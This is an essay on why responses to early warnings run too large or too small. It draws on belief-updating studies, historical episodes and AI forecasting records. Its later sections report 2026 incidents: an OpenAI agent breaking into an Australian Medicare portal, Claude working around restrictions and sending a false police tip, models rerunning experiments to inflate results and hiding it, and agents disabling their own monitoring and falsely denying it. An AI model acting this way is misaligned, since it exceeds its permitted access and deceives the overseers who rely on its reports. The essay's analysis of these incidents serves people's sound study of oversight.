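They then studied more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and some 20 years of prices for options, which are in effect bets on the future level of the American stock market. Nobody knows the correct odds at each moment of a game, so they used a test that doesn't need them. If beliefs move for good reasons, people must on average become more certain of the result. Odds that rise by 3 points and then fall back by 3 have moved without making anyone more certain. Early in games, and until a few weeks before an option expired, prices moved more than the growth in certainty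 could justify. Near the end, prices tended to move too little.

### How this works as evidence on a threat builds up

Suppose a new threat starts with a 1 per cent chance of being real. Over some months, ten weak reports appear, each 1.1 times more likely if the threat is real than if it isn't, followed by two strong reports, each 20 times more likely if the threat is real. An exact reasoner starts with odds of 1 to 99 and multiplies them by 1.1 for each weak report and by 20 for each strong one (Bayes' rule). The third column applies the formula from the card experiment to each report separately, so that the average person treats 1.1 as about 1.16 and 20 as about 7.6.

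| Evidence so far | Exact probability | What the formula predicts people believe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Ten weak reports | 2.6 per cent | 4.2 per cent |
| First strong report | 34 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Second strong report | 91 per cent | 72 per cent |

Suppose a minor precaution, such as stockpiling masks, is worthwhile when the probability of the threat exceeds 3 per cent, and a major one, such as closing schools, when it exceeds 30 per cent. People who reason this way buy masks after the weak reports, when they should still wait, and keep schools open after the first strong report, when they should close them. So they take minor precautions too early and major ones too late, and they can make both errors about the same threat within a few months.

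In several of the cases, the response did not match the strength of the evidence. In 1976 a cluster of infections at one army base led to a national programme. In February 2020 strong evidence that a dangerous virus had left China led to little beyond planning.

The prediction depends on how the news arrives. If a committee pools the ten weak reports into a single review and people judge that review as a whole, the formula gives 2.3 per cent, slightly below the exact answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), participants who saw three cards at once changed their beliefs less than those who saw one card carrying the same information. A series of alarming stories may therefore have more effect than a careful report that combines them.

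The participants also misjudged which evidence was worth buying. When cards were only 52.5 or 55 per cent reliable and not worth their price, most people bought at least one. When cards were 73 per cent reliable and the best choice was to buy three, 81 per cent bought fewer. An agency that behaved this way would commission too many small studies and too few decisive ones.

This explanation has limits. Augenblick and colleagues assume that people notice the evidence and know which way it points. Warnings about a new danger often fail at that stage, as when nobody at the IMF followed up its own experts' work on mortgage securities. Policymakers also disagree and negotiate, and a group can be slow to respond even when its members are not, as with economists' consensus forecasts. The bias was weaker in people with more practice at the task, so it may be stronger for new threats, which hardly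 anybody has practice judging.

Other researchers have found that people do not always overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2023), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, predict overreaction when a situation is complex or the evidence noisy, and underreaction when the situation is simple and the evidence precise. A later version of the paper notes that people typically underreact in laboratory studies, which use simple settings, while overreaction is more common in financial markets. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that someone who neglects several features of the evidence at once can overreact to both weak and strong evidence. A new virus or technology is usually complex, with many features to neglect, so it is uncertain whether people will underreact to strong evidence about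 it as reliably as they did in the card experiments.

### What the situation allows

Individual psychology can't be the whole explanation, because the same people behaved differently in different situations. Five conditions might matter: a fixed deadline, a cheap fix that already exists, a clear cause, harm that would fall on the decision-makers, and an institution ready to act. The table compares nine episodes on these conditions. The entries are judgements, and the last column repeats the earlier scores for the scale of the response.

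| Episode | Deadline | Cheap fix | Clear cause | Deciders exposed | Institution ready | Scale of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too large |
| H1N1, 2009 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Too large in some rich countries |
| Ebola, to August 2014 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Too small |
| Covid-19 in the UK, first wave | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Too small |
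| CFCs in spray cans, 1974–80 | No | Yes | Disputed | Slightly | Partly | About right where banned |
| Other CFCs, 1980–86 | No | No | Disputed | Slightly | Partly | Too small |
| Y2K, 1996–99 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | About right to too large |
| Credit boom, 2004–07 | No | No | Disputed | Not while it lasted | Yes | Too small |
| Climate change, 1990–2015 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Too small |

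Of the five conditions, the availability of a cheap fix best separates the episodes. The response was about right or too large in all four episodes that had a cheap fix, and too small in all five that lacked one. If cheap fixes had nothing to do with the scale of response, a split that clean would come up about once in 126 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because there were five conditions to choose from, the two flu episodes are hardly independent, and these same cases suggested the idea.

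CFCs are a better test because the chemical, the science and most of the governments were the same for every use. Countries that banned CFCs in spray cans still allowed them in refrigerators, where no substitute was ready.

An early response can create the fix that makes a larger response possible, so having a fix isn't just luck. DuPont stopped looking for CFC substitutes when it no longer expected regulation, and German subsidies helped make solar panels cheap. But cheap clean energy hasn't been enough to close the gap on climate change since 2015, partly because replacing existing power stations and cars takes decades.

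A deadline seems to add to the effect of a fix. All three episodes with deadlines also had fixes, and in all three at least part of the response was too large. Manufacturers had to start making flu vaccine months before anyone knew whether it was needed, and firms had to repair their computer systems before the year 2000. A deadline forces people to decide before the evidence is complete, which prevents delay but also rules out waiting a little, the easiest kind of caution.

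The other conditions explain the response less well. The cause of climate change was clear for decades while emissions rose. British ministers were as exposed to Covid-19 as anyone else, and the Prime Minister was admitted to intensive care. The IMF was responsible for watching for financial trouble, but it had reassured its members.

### Shocks that led to treaties and shocks that didn't

A dramatic event can change these conditions quickly, so people who warn of a danger sometimes hope for one. Such events have had mixed results, even for nuclear accidents and epidemics, where international agencies already existed.

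| Shock | Harm in other countries | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none | Voluntary safety reviews, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | Two binding conventions within five months |
| SARS, 2003 | Cases in about 30 countries | Stronger international health rules in 2005 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Slight | A non-binding action plan |
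| Ebola, 2014 | Mostly three neighbouring countries | No new treaty |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Everywhere | A pandemic treaty in 2025, without the United States |

Almost everything favoured an international response to Chernobyl. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, and nobody could doubt where it came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the Soviet Union as a member, experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and lawyers who could draft a treaty. Three Mile Island, by contrast, released very little radiation and exposed failings that the United States could correct alone.

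Covid-19 did far more harm across borders than Chernobyl, but the pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate and gives nobody the power to enforce it. Shared harm therefore can't be enough to produce a strong treaty quickly. Countries argued about where the virus had come from, the United States and China were already rivals, and rich countries had just bought most of the vaccine for themselves.

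The difference may lie in what governments had to give up. The Chernobyl conventions required them to report an accident promptly and to help one another afterwards, so they had to give up little until an accident happened. A pandemic treaty that worked would require them to share vaccines during an emergency, when their own voters most want the doses.

Six shocks can't separate the effects of so many conditions, and people chose these six because they are famous. A treaty is also a poor measure of whether a response was the right size. Fukushima produced no new treaty partly because countries had already agreed to conventions on notification and reactor safety. Three Mile Island produced none either, but it led to much stricter rules for American plants and to a new industry body that inspected them and compared their records. Nuclear operators around the world copied that body after Chernobyl,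 seven years later.

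## How forecasts and responses about AI have erred so far

AI has caused no disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or Covid-19. The record so far consists of forecasts, disputed warnings and a series of small incidents, most of them recent. People who argue about that record tend to mix up how capable AI has become, how much harm it has done, and how well companies and governments have responded. Someone can be right about AI's capability and wrong about its harm, so each of the three needs its own assessment.

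### What forecasters expected AI to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the outcomes, so hindsight couldn't affect which forecasts they counted, unlike in most audits of past warnings.

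The clearest results on AI concern three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
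| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4 per cent | 9.3 per cent |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 per cent | 20.1 per cent |
| Gold-medal standard at the olympiad | 8.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated the chance of all four outcomes. This is weaker evidence than four separate errors would be, because the same general improvement in language models drove all four results. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If they were fully correlated, the chance could be as high as 2.3 per cent, the superforecasters' figure for the least likely outcome. Even that is low enough to suggest a real error. The experts' corresponding figure, 8.6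 per cent, could more easily be bad luck.

The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Their low forecasts therefore seem to be specific to AI, rather than part of a general scepticism about new technology.

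*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported on a later panel run by the institute. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was close. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. One round surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

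One-year forecasts have been more accurate than the tournament's. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared a survey's median forecasts with end-of-2025 results on five benchmarks. The medians were basically right on two and fairly close on two more. On the fifth, Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low, apparently because some respondents thought the test looked hard and did not extend the existing trend.

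### How long a task AI can do

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of well-specified tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which this predicted chance is 50 per cent. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

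In March 2025 the best public model had a time horizon of about one hour, and horizons had historically doubled about every seven months. At that rate the best model would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been too low by a factor of nearly four.

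METR's estimates of AI time horizons (the length of task a model can complete) are less reliable than its estimate of how fast they are growing. Its earlier tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, so its staff added harder ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis of the earlier data (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These errors changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, because they moved old and new models together. The blogger could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the trend.

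Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, show how easily a forecaster can overcorrect. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. If METR's 27 hours is a fair measure, her first forecast was nearly right and her second was about four times too high. The comparison is rough, since METR had changed its tasks by November and the year isn't over. But she revised her forecast a long way in response to the 12-hour estimate, which was very uncertain (its range was 5 to 66 hours), much as individual economists do when they revise theirs.

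Success on these tasks is also weaker evidence of ability at ordinary work than the hours suggest. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and unclear goals. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark trends with OpenAI's measurements on its own staff's work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the trend implied that the best models could handle tasks of 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated, not measured directly, and some of the staff's requests may have been impossible. Even so, differences in method alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

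METR's November results also show that models do worse on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

On the other hand, AI may already be speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as in the period before October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these findings properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October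 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that AI was much better at AI research than he had realised. He has studied the question for years, so this is another case of an expert underestimating AI.

### Forecasts that ran too high

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because software would be better than radiologists at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Software had become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do, and take legal responsibility for the result.

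Forecasts of self-driving cars went wrong in a similar way. Also in 2016, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither prediction came true. The technology did work, but it was years behind these forecasts. By the spring of 2025, Waymo, a sister company of Google, was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week, though only in a few American cities.

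AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions, of which five have been settled. Only the forecast of an olympiad gold medal came true. The four misses were Hinton's forecast and the forecasts that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme, so its 20 per cent success rate is no guide to forecasts in general. Some forecasts that miss their date also come true soon afterwards. For example, AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

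Some careful forecasters also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had thought an eight-hour time horizon was possible by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI progressing to superintelligence within about three years. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they predicted. They raised their estimate to about 75 per cent in July 2026.

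In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether models can do AI research without help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers gave each of two models 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, without internet access, and asked it to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with a recent method devised by people, which neither model had seen. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain once the researchers allowed for its slower training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that random variation would make their methods look better, and disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during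 training still didn't match it.

This is a single research problem, and Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65 per cent on tasks from Epoch's daily work. A colleague had run an earlier trial in which AI failed every task, and he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

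Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has a stake in the result, but his ranking of superforecasters and experts matches the results of the institute's tournament. Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low, while forecasts that AI would take over a whole occupation by a given date have mostly been too high.

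### Warnings of harm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the model in stages, and when it published the full version in November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 did little harm, so the warning overstated the risk. The response delayed one research model by about nine months, which was a small and reasonable precaution when nobody knew how people would use it. OpenAI had warned only of ordinary misuse, though people now sometimes cite GPT-2 as a failed prediction of catastrophe.

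Warnings about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) were louder. In January 2024, at the start of a year in which about half the world's adults could vote, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Within weeks, American regulators ruled that such calls were illegal. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found that about half were not meant to deceive anyone. They also argued that campaigners could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI. No researcher has shown that deepfakes decided a national election, though it is hard to measure what changes a vote. The quick response may have deterred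 some people, but the low cost of making deceptive material without AI suggests that the danger was smaller than people feared.

It is too early to judge warnings about AI's effect on jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, and the findings of studies from 2026 are mixed.

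| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, United States, August | Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers; no widespread displacement |
| Banque de France, October | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but total headcount did not clearly fall |
| Statistics Canada, reported in November | No broad evidence of large cuts in hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |
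| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, November | 1.5 million fewer American office jobs than the trend before the pandemic would predict, with AI as a possible cause |

These findings conflict less than their headlines do. Employers can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off, so young people may lose out while total employment barely changes. The American and Canadian figures also cover a period of high interest rates and a slowdown after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. The changes so far fall well short of mass job loss, but they don't refute a forecast that has more than three years to run.

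### Harms that got less attention

Officials worried about deepfakes in elections, but most deepfakes were sexual. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent as pornography, almost all of it showing women who had not consented. Laws came slowly. By early 2026 regulators in several countries were investigating the social network X because people were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real people. This was a missed warning, because the evidence had been public for more than six years.

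Few people expected that large numbers of users would confide in chatbots during a crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure harm that ChatGPT caused. But several families have sued OpenAI over relatives' suicides, and the company had released the product to hundreds of millions of people before publishing such an estimate. Researchers at DeepMind, led by Laura Weidinger, had listed misplaced trust in humanlike chatbots as a risk in 2021, but their warning never became prominent.

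### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

At a conference in December 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that advocates of AI safety had a "crying wolf problem", because people were discounting their predictions as companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end. Others argue more broadly that people have always thought new technology would destroy the world.

Lay people's past fears of new technology are weak evidence against warnings that come from specialists. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s were rightly afraid of overhead electric wires, but hardly anyone credible thought either would end civilisation. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because it might create a black hole. Physicists examined the idea and agreed there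 was no danger. With AI, some of the best-known researchers are themselves worried. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Experts have also been wrong about catastrophes, as with the famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968.

The narrower charge has more merit, because some advocates proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, suggested strict requirements for any model trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Meta had already released such a model for anybody to download. An open letter that year asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies have since released many stronger models, and no catastrophe has followed. People who remember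 the letter can reasonably feel that the danger was overstated.

However, neither the letter nor the proposal contained a dated forecast of disaster. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent can ask for caution and still expect nothing to happen. Headlines have also made warnings sound firmer than they were. In June 2023 newspapers reported that Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, had said AI could kill many humans within two years. He had been describing threats that models might make possible by then, such as help with building biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would give such help. Nobody knows of an attack that relied on help of this kind, so the warning is still disputed.

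A few quiet years are weak evidence against a long-range forecast. Someone who thought in 2023 that there was an even chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, with the risk spread steadily over the decade, should have put the probability of three quiet years at 81 per cent. Someone who thought there was an even chance within two years should have put it at only 35 per cent, so those years count more against that forecast. Some prominent advocates, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, usually refuse to give dates. That is honest if they have no idea when the danger will come, but no quiet year can then count against their warnings, so listeners can reasonably discount the warnings somewhat.

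A good record on short-term questions doesn't settle the argument either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions, such as the one about the olympiad gold medal, and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

Other critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, argue that poor security caused the summer's hacking incidents and that talk of "rogue" models lets companies shift the blame onto their products. Their argument can be checked against the details of the incidents.

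### Ninety-two days in Australia

In June 2026 someone at OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files. The dates below come from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November, on which Information Age based *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

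| Period, 2026 | What was happening | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI's staff had not recorded the breach | Up to 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI's security team had recorded it but had not told Australia | At least 29 days |
| 10 to 19 September | Australian officials found the email, checked it and told the Prime Minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI was responsible for about nine-tenths of the delay. The first period is partly excusable, because its staff were searching back through billions of test and training runs. The second is harder to excuse. A California law passed in 2025 gives large AI developers 15 days to report the most serious safety incidents. The Medicare breach probably falls outside the law's definition, but the deadline suggests how quickly lawmakers thought a company could report. OpenAI eventually wrote to an address meant for tip-offs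 from the public, where its message went unread for almost 36 hours.

OpenAI's staff found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Even so, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He raised the matter in a UN speech and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The government has since set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

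OpenAI could have anticipated this kind of behaviour. In September 2024 it described a hacking test in which the target computer had failed to start. Its model o1 found a mistake in the configuration of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read the answer from there. The stakes were small, but that case also showed that a model that can't reach its goal in the expected way may use another that its makers did not intend. Given that evidence, letting an agent without the usual safeguards use the live internet unmonitored was an underreaction. Gebru and Bender are right that this was a security failure, but the agent's behaviour still matters because it is the reason better security was needed.

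### A false tip, and what the companies changed

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a website where Philadelphia police collect information on unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted nobody's time. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, along with other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

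In both the Philadelphia and Medicare cases, the harm was minor, an outside organisation was affected, and the company took about two months to notice. The two companies had different models and staff, so their shared weakness was probably that neither was checking its logs for such incidents as the tests ran. The cases can't show how often these incidents happen, because they come from the companies' own searches.

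Once the companies knew, they acted faster and gave up more. On 18 August, according to *Axios*, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its frontier training now runs without live internet access and staff can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) collects press reports of the change from October. Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

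METR estimates that the length of task a model can do doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, an 11-day pause sets a company back by about a tenth of a doubling, or roughly 7 per cent. That matters in a close race, but a serious breach would do far more harm. Losing live internet access may matter more than the pause, because agents that will work on the internet need somewhere to practise. Whether the companies' response is too large depends on how well simulated websites can replace real ones, and there is no public evidence on that yet.

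The pauses are also subject to the prevention paradox. If no serious incident follows, OpenAI's staff will say the new controls worked, and critics will say the danger was never large. The best available check would be how often the controls block agents from reaching the internet. Frequent blocks would show that the controls are having an effect, but if agents almost never try, the precaution may have been more than the problem needed. OpenAI says its strongest models continually test the containment, so the company should be able to produce this figure.

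### Scores

Several outcomes are too recent to score, including the effect of AI on jobs, the size of the companies' responses to the 2026 incidents, Australia's planned law, and METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Warnings of catastrophe can't be scored either, unless they came with a date that has passed.

| Part of the problem | Forecast | Timing of response | Scale of response | Who erred |
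|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests that a computer can mark, 2022–26 | Mostly too low | Not scored | Not scored | Superforecasters most, then experts |
| AI replacing radiologists and drivers, 2016–25 | Too high | Not scored | Not scored | Researchers and company leaders |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Harm too high | Prompt | Small and defensible | OpenAI, slightly |
| Deepfakes in the 2024 elections | Harm too high | Prompt in the United States | Not scored | Experts and commentators |
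| Sexual deepfakes, 2019–26 | Little public forecast | Years late | Too small | Governments and platforms |
| Users in distress, to 2025 | Little public forecast | Late | Too small at first | AI companies |
| Job losses | Too early to score | Too early to score | Too early to score | Unknown |
| Agents acting on outside websites, 2026 | Too low | Detection and reporting late; action prompt afterwards | Too small beforehand; too early to score since | AI companies |

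## Deciding how strongly to respond to an early AI warning

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had twice weakened the system that watches them for misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team during a repair because of an earlier instruction not to send messages. Another removed a program's link to the monitor so that the program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't. Both were doing internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not consider these its most severe incidents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The company said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

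Someone has to decide how to respond to a signal like this before anyone knows what it means. One way is to state the danger, choose a base rate for it, estimate how much more likely the signal would be if the danger were real, update, and compare the result with the action threshold for each possible response. The wording of the danger matters because "AI may cause a catastrophe" and "these models tend to get around oversight" have different base rates. The example here uses the second.

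### Which past cases resemble AI

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser and Jonah Sinick looked for past events that might show how governments would handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. They worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which aims to make the arrival of smarter-than-human AI go well. Their *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* lists six ways a past case could resemble AGI. The table applies these to the five cases. All the entries are rough judgements. Muehlhauser and Sinick did not assess pandemics or Y2K, so the entries for those two are new.

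| Feature | Pandemics | Ozone | Y2K | Finance | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat arrives at an unpredictable time | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| World has little experience of it | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Countries must coordinate | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Partly | Yes |
| Much careful work needed in advance | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Policymakers have strong personal reasons to act | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Partly | Slightly |
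| Failure would be a global disaster | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |

Pandemics are the closest comparison to AGI, but Muehlhauser and Sinick only listed them for later study. They thought climate change was too different from AGI to teach much, because its harm would be much smaller and would fall mostly on poor people rather than on policymakers. They saw a small reason for concern in the 2008 financial crisis, because powerful people had ignored unlikely disasters and each agency could assume the problem was another's responsibility. They described these views as initial. In choosing cases to compare, they also assumed that AGI could be a global disaster, which is part of what sceptics dispute.

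The list leaves out whether a cheap fix exists, the condition that best separated strong responses from weak ones in the earlier cases. The monitoring incidents have at least a partial one, because a company can stop agents from changing monitoring code without a person's approval. Nobody has a cheap way to make sure that a very capable model shares its makers' aims. If the earlier pattern holds, companies will fix the monitoring problem promptly, and may even overdo it, but will do too little about the broader problem of models' aims.

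In *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts looked for cases in which people had worked on a severe, new problem at least a decade ahead, without wide scientific support or feedback on whether the work was succeeding. He scored each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, giving the most weight to how many years ahead people had acted and the next most to how little feedback they had. No case scored higher than the reference case (7.24), the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions from reaching Germany. Y2K scored 5.76. The ranking means little, because Korzekwa spent only about half an hour on each case and his high estimates were on average 80 per cent above his low ones.

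Korzekwa's finding about feedback is more useful. People who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had some, as the planners for Hurricane Katrina did from earlier hurricanes. He thought this could mean either that feedback is common and AI will provide it too, or that AI is unusual because the first serious failure may leave no second chance. The 2026 incidents favour the first interpretation for current models, since agents have misbehaved in small ways that companies have been able to study. They are weaker evidence about a future model that could hide what it was doing.

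Mazur's 58 per cent is too high a base rate for early AI warnings, because his warnings had already made national news, and one could prove true without the harm being large. The right figure would be the share of past AI incidents that later testing traced to a general tendency, but nobody seems to have published it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which began in September 2026 with six reports, could eventually provide it if the company also records what each investigation concluded. Until then the base rate has to be a range, so the example starts at 5 per cent and then tries 1 and 20.

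### How much the signal says

The next step is to estimate the signal's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the threat is real than if it isn't. An alarming story can have a ratio close to one. For example, if agents do enough work, some will remove a monitor by mistake, so finding a case or two may be nearly certain whether or not the threat is real.

Suppose OpenAI's agents do a million coding tasks a month. Suppose harmless models would remove a monitor twice a month on average, and models with a tendency to evade oversight would do it ten times. If the cases are independent, the likelihood ratio for seeing *k* of them in a month is

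5^*k* × e^−8,

where 5 is the ratio of the two averages and 8 is the difference between them.

| Cases found in a month | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
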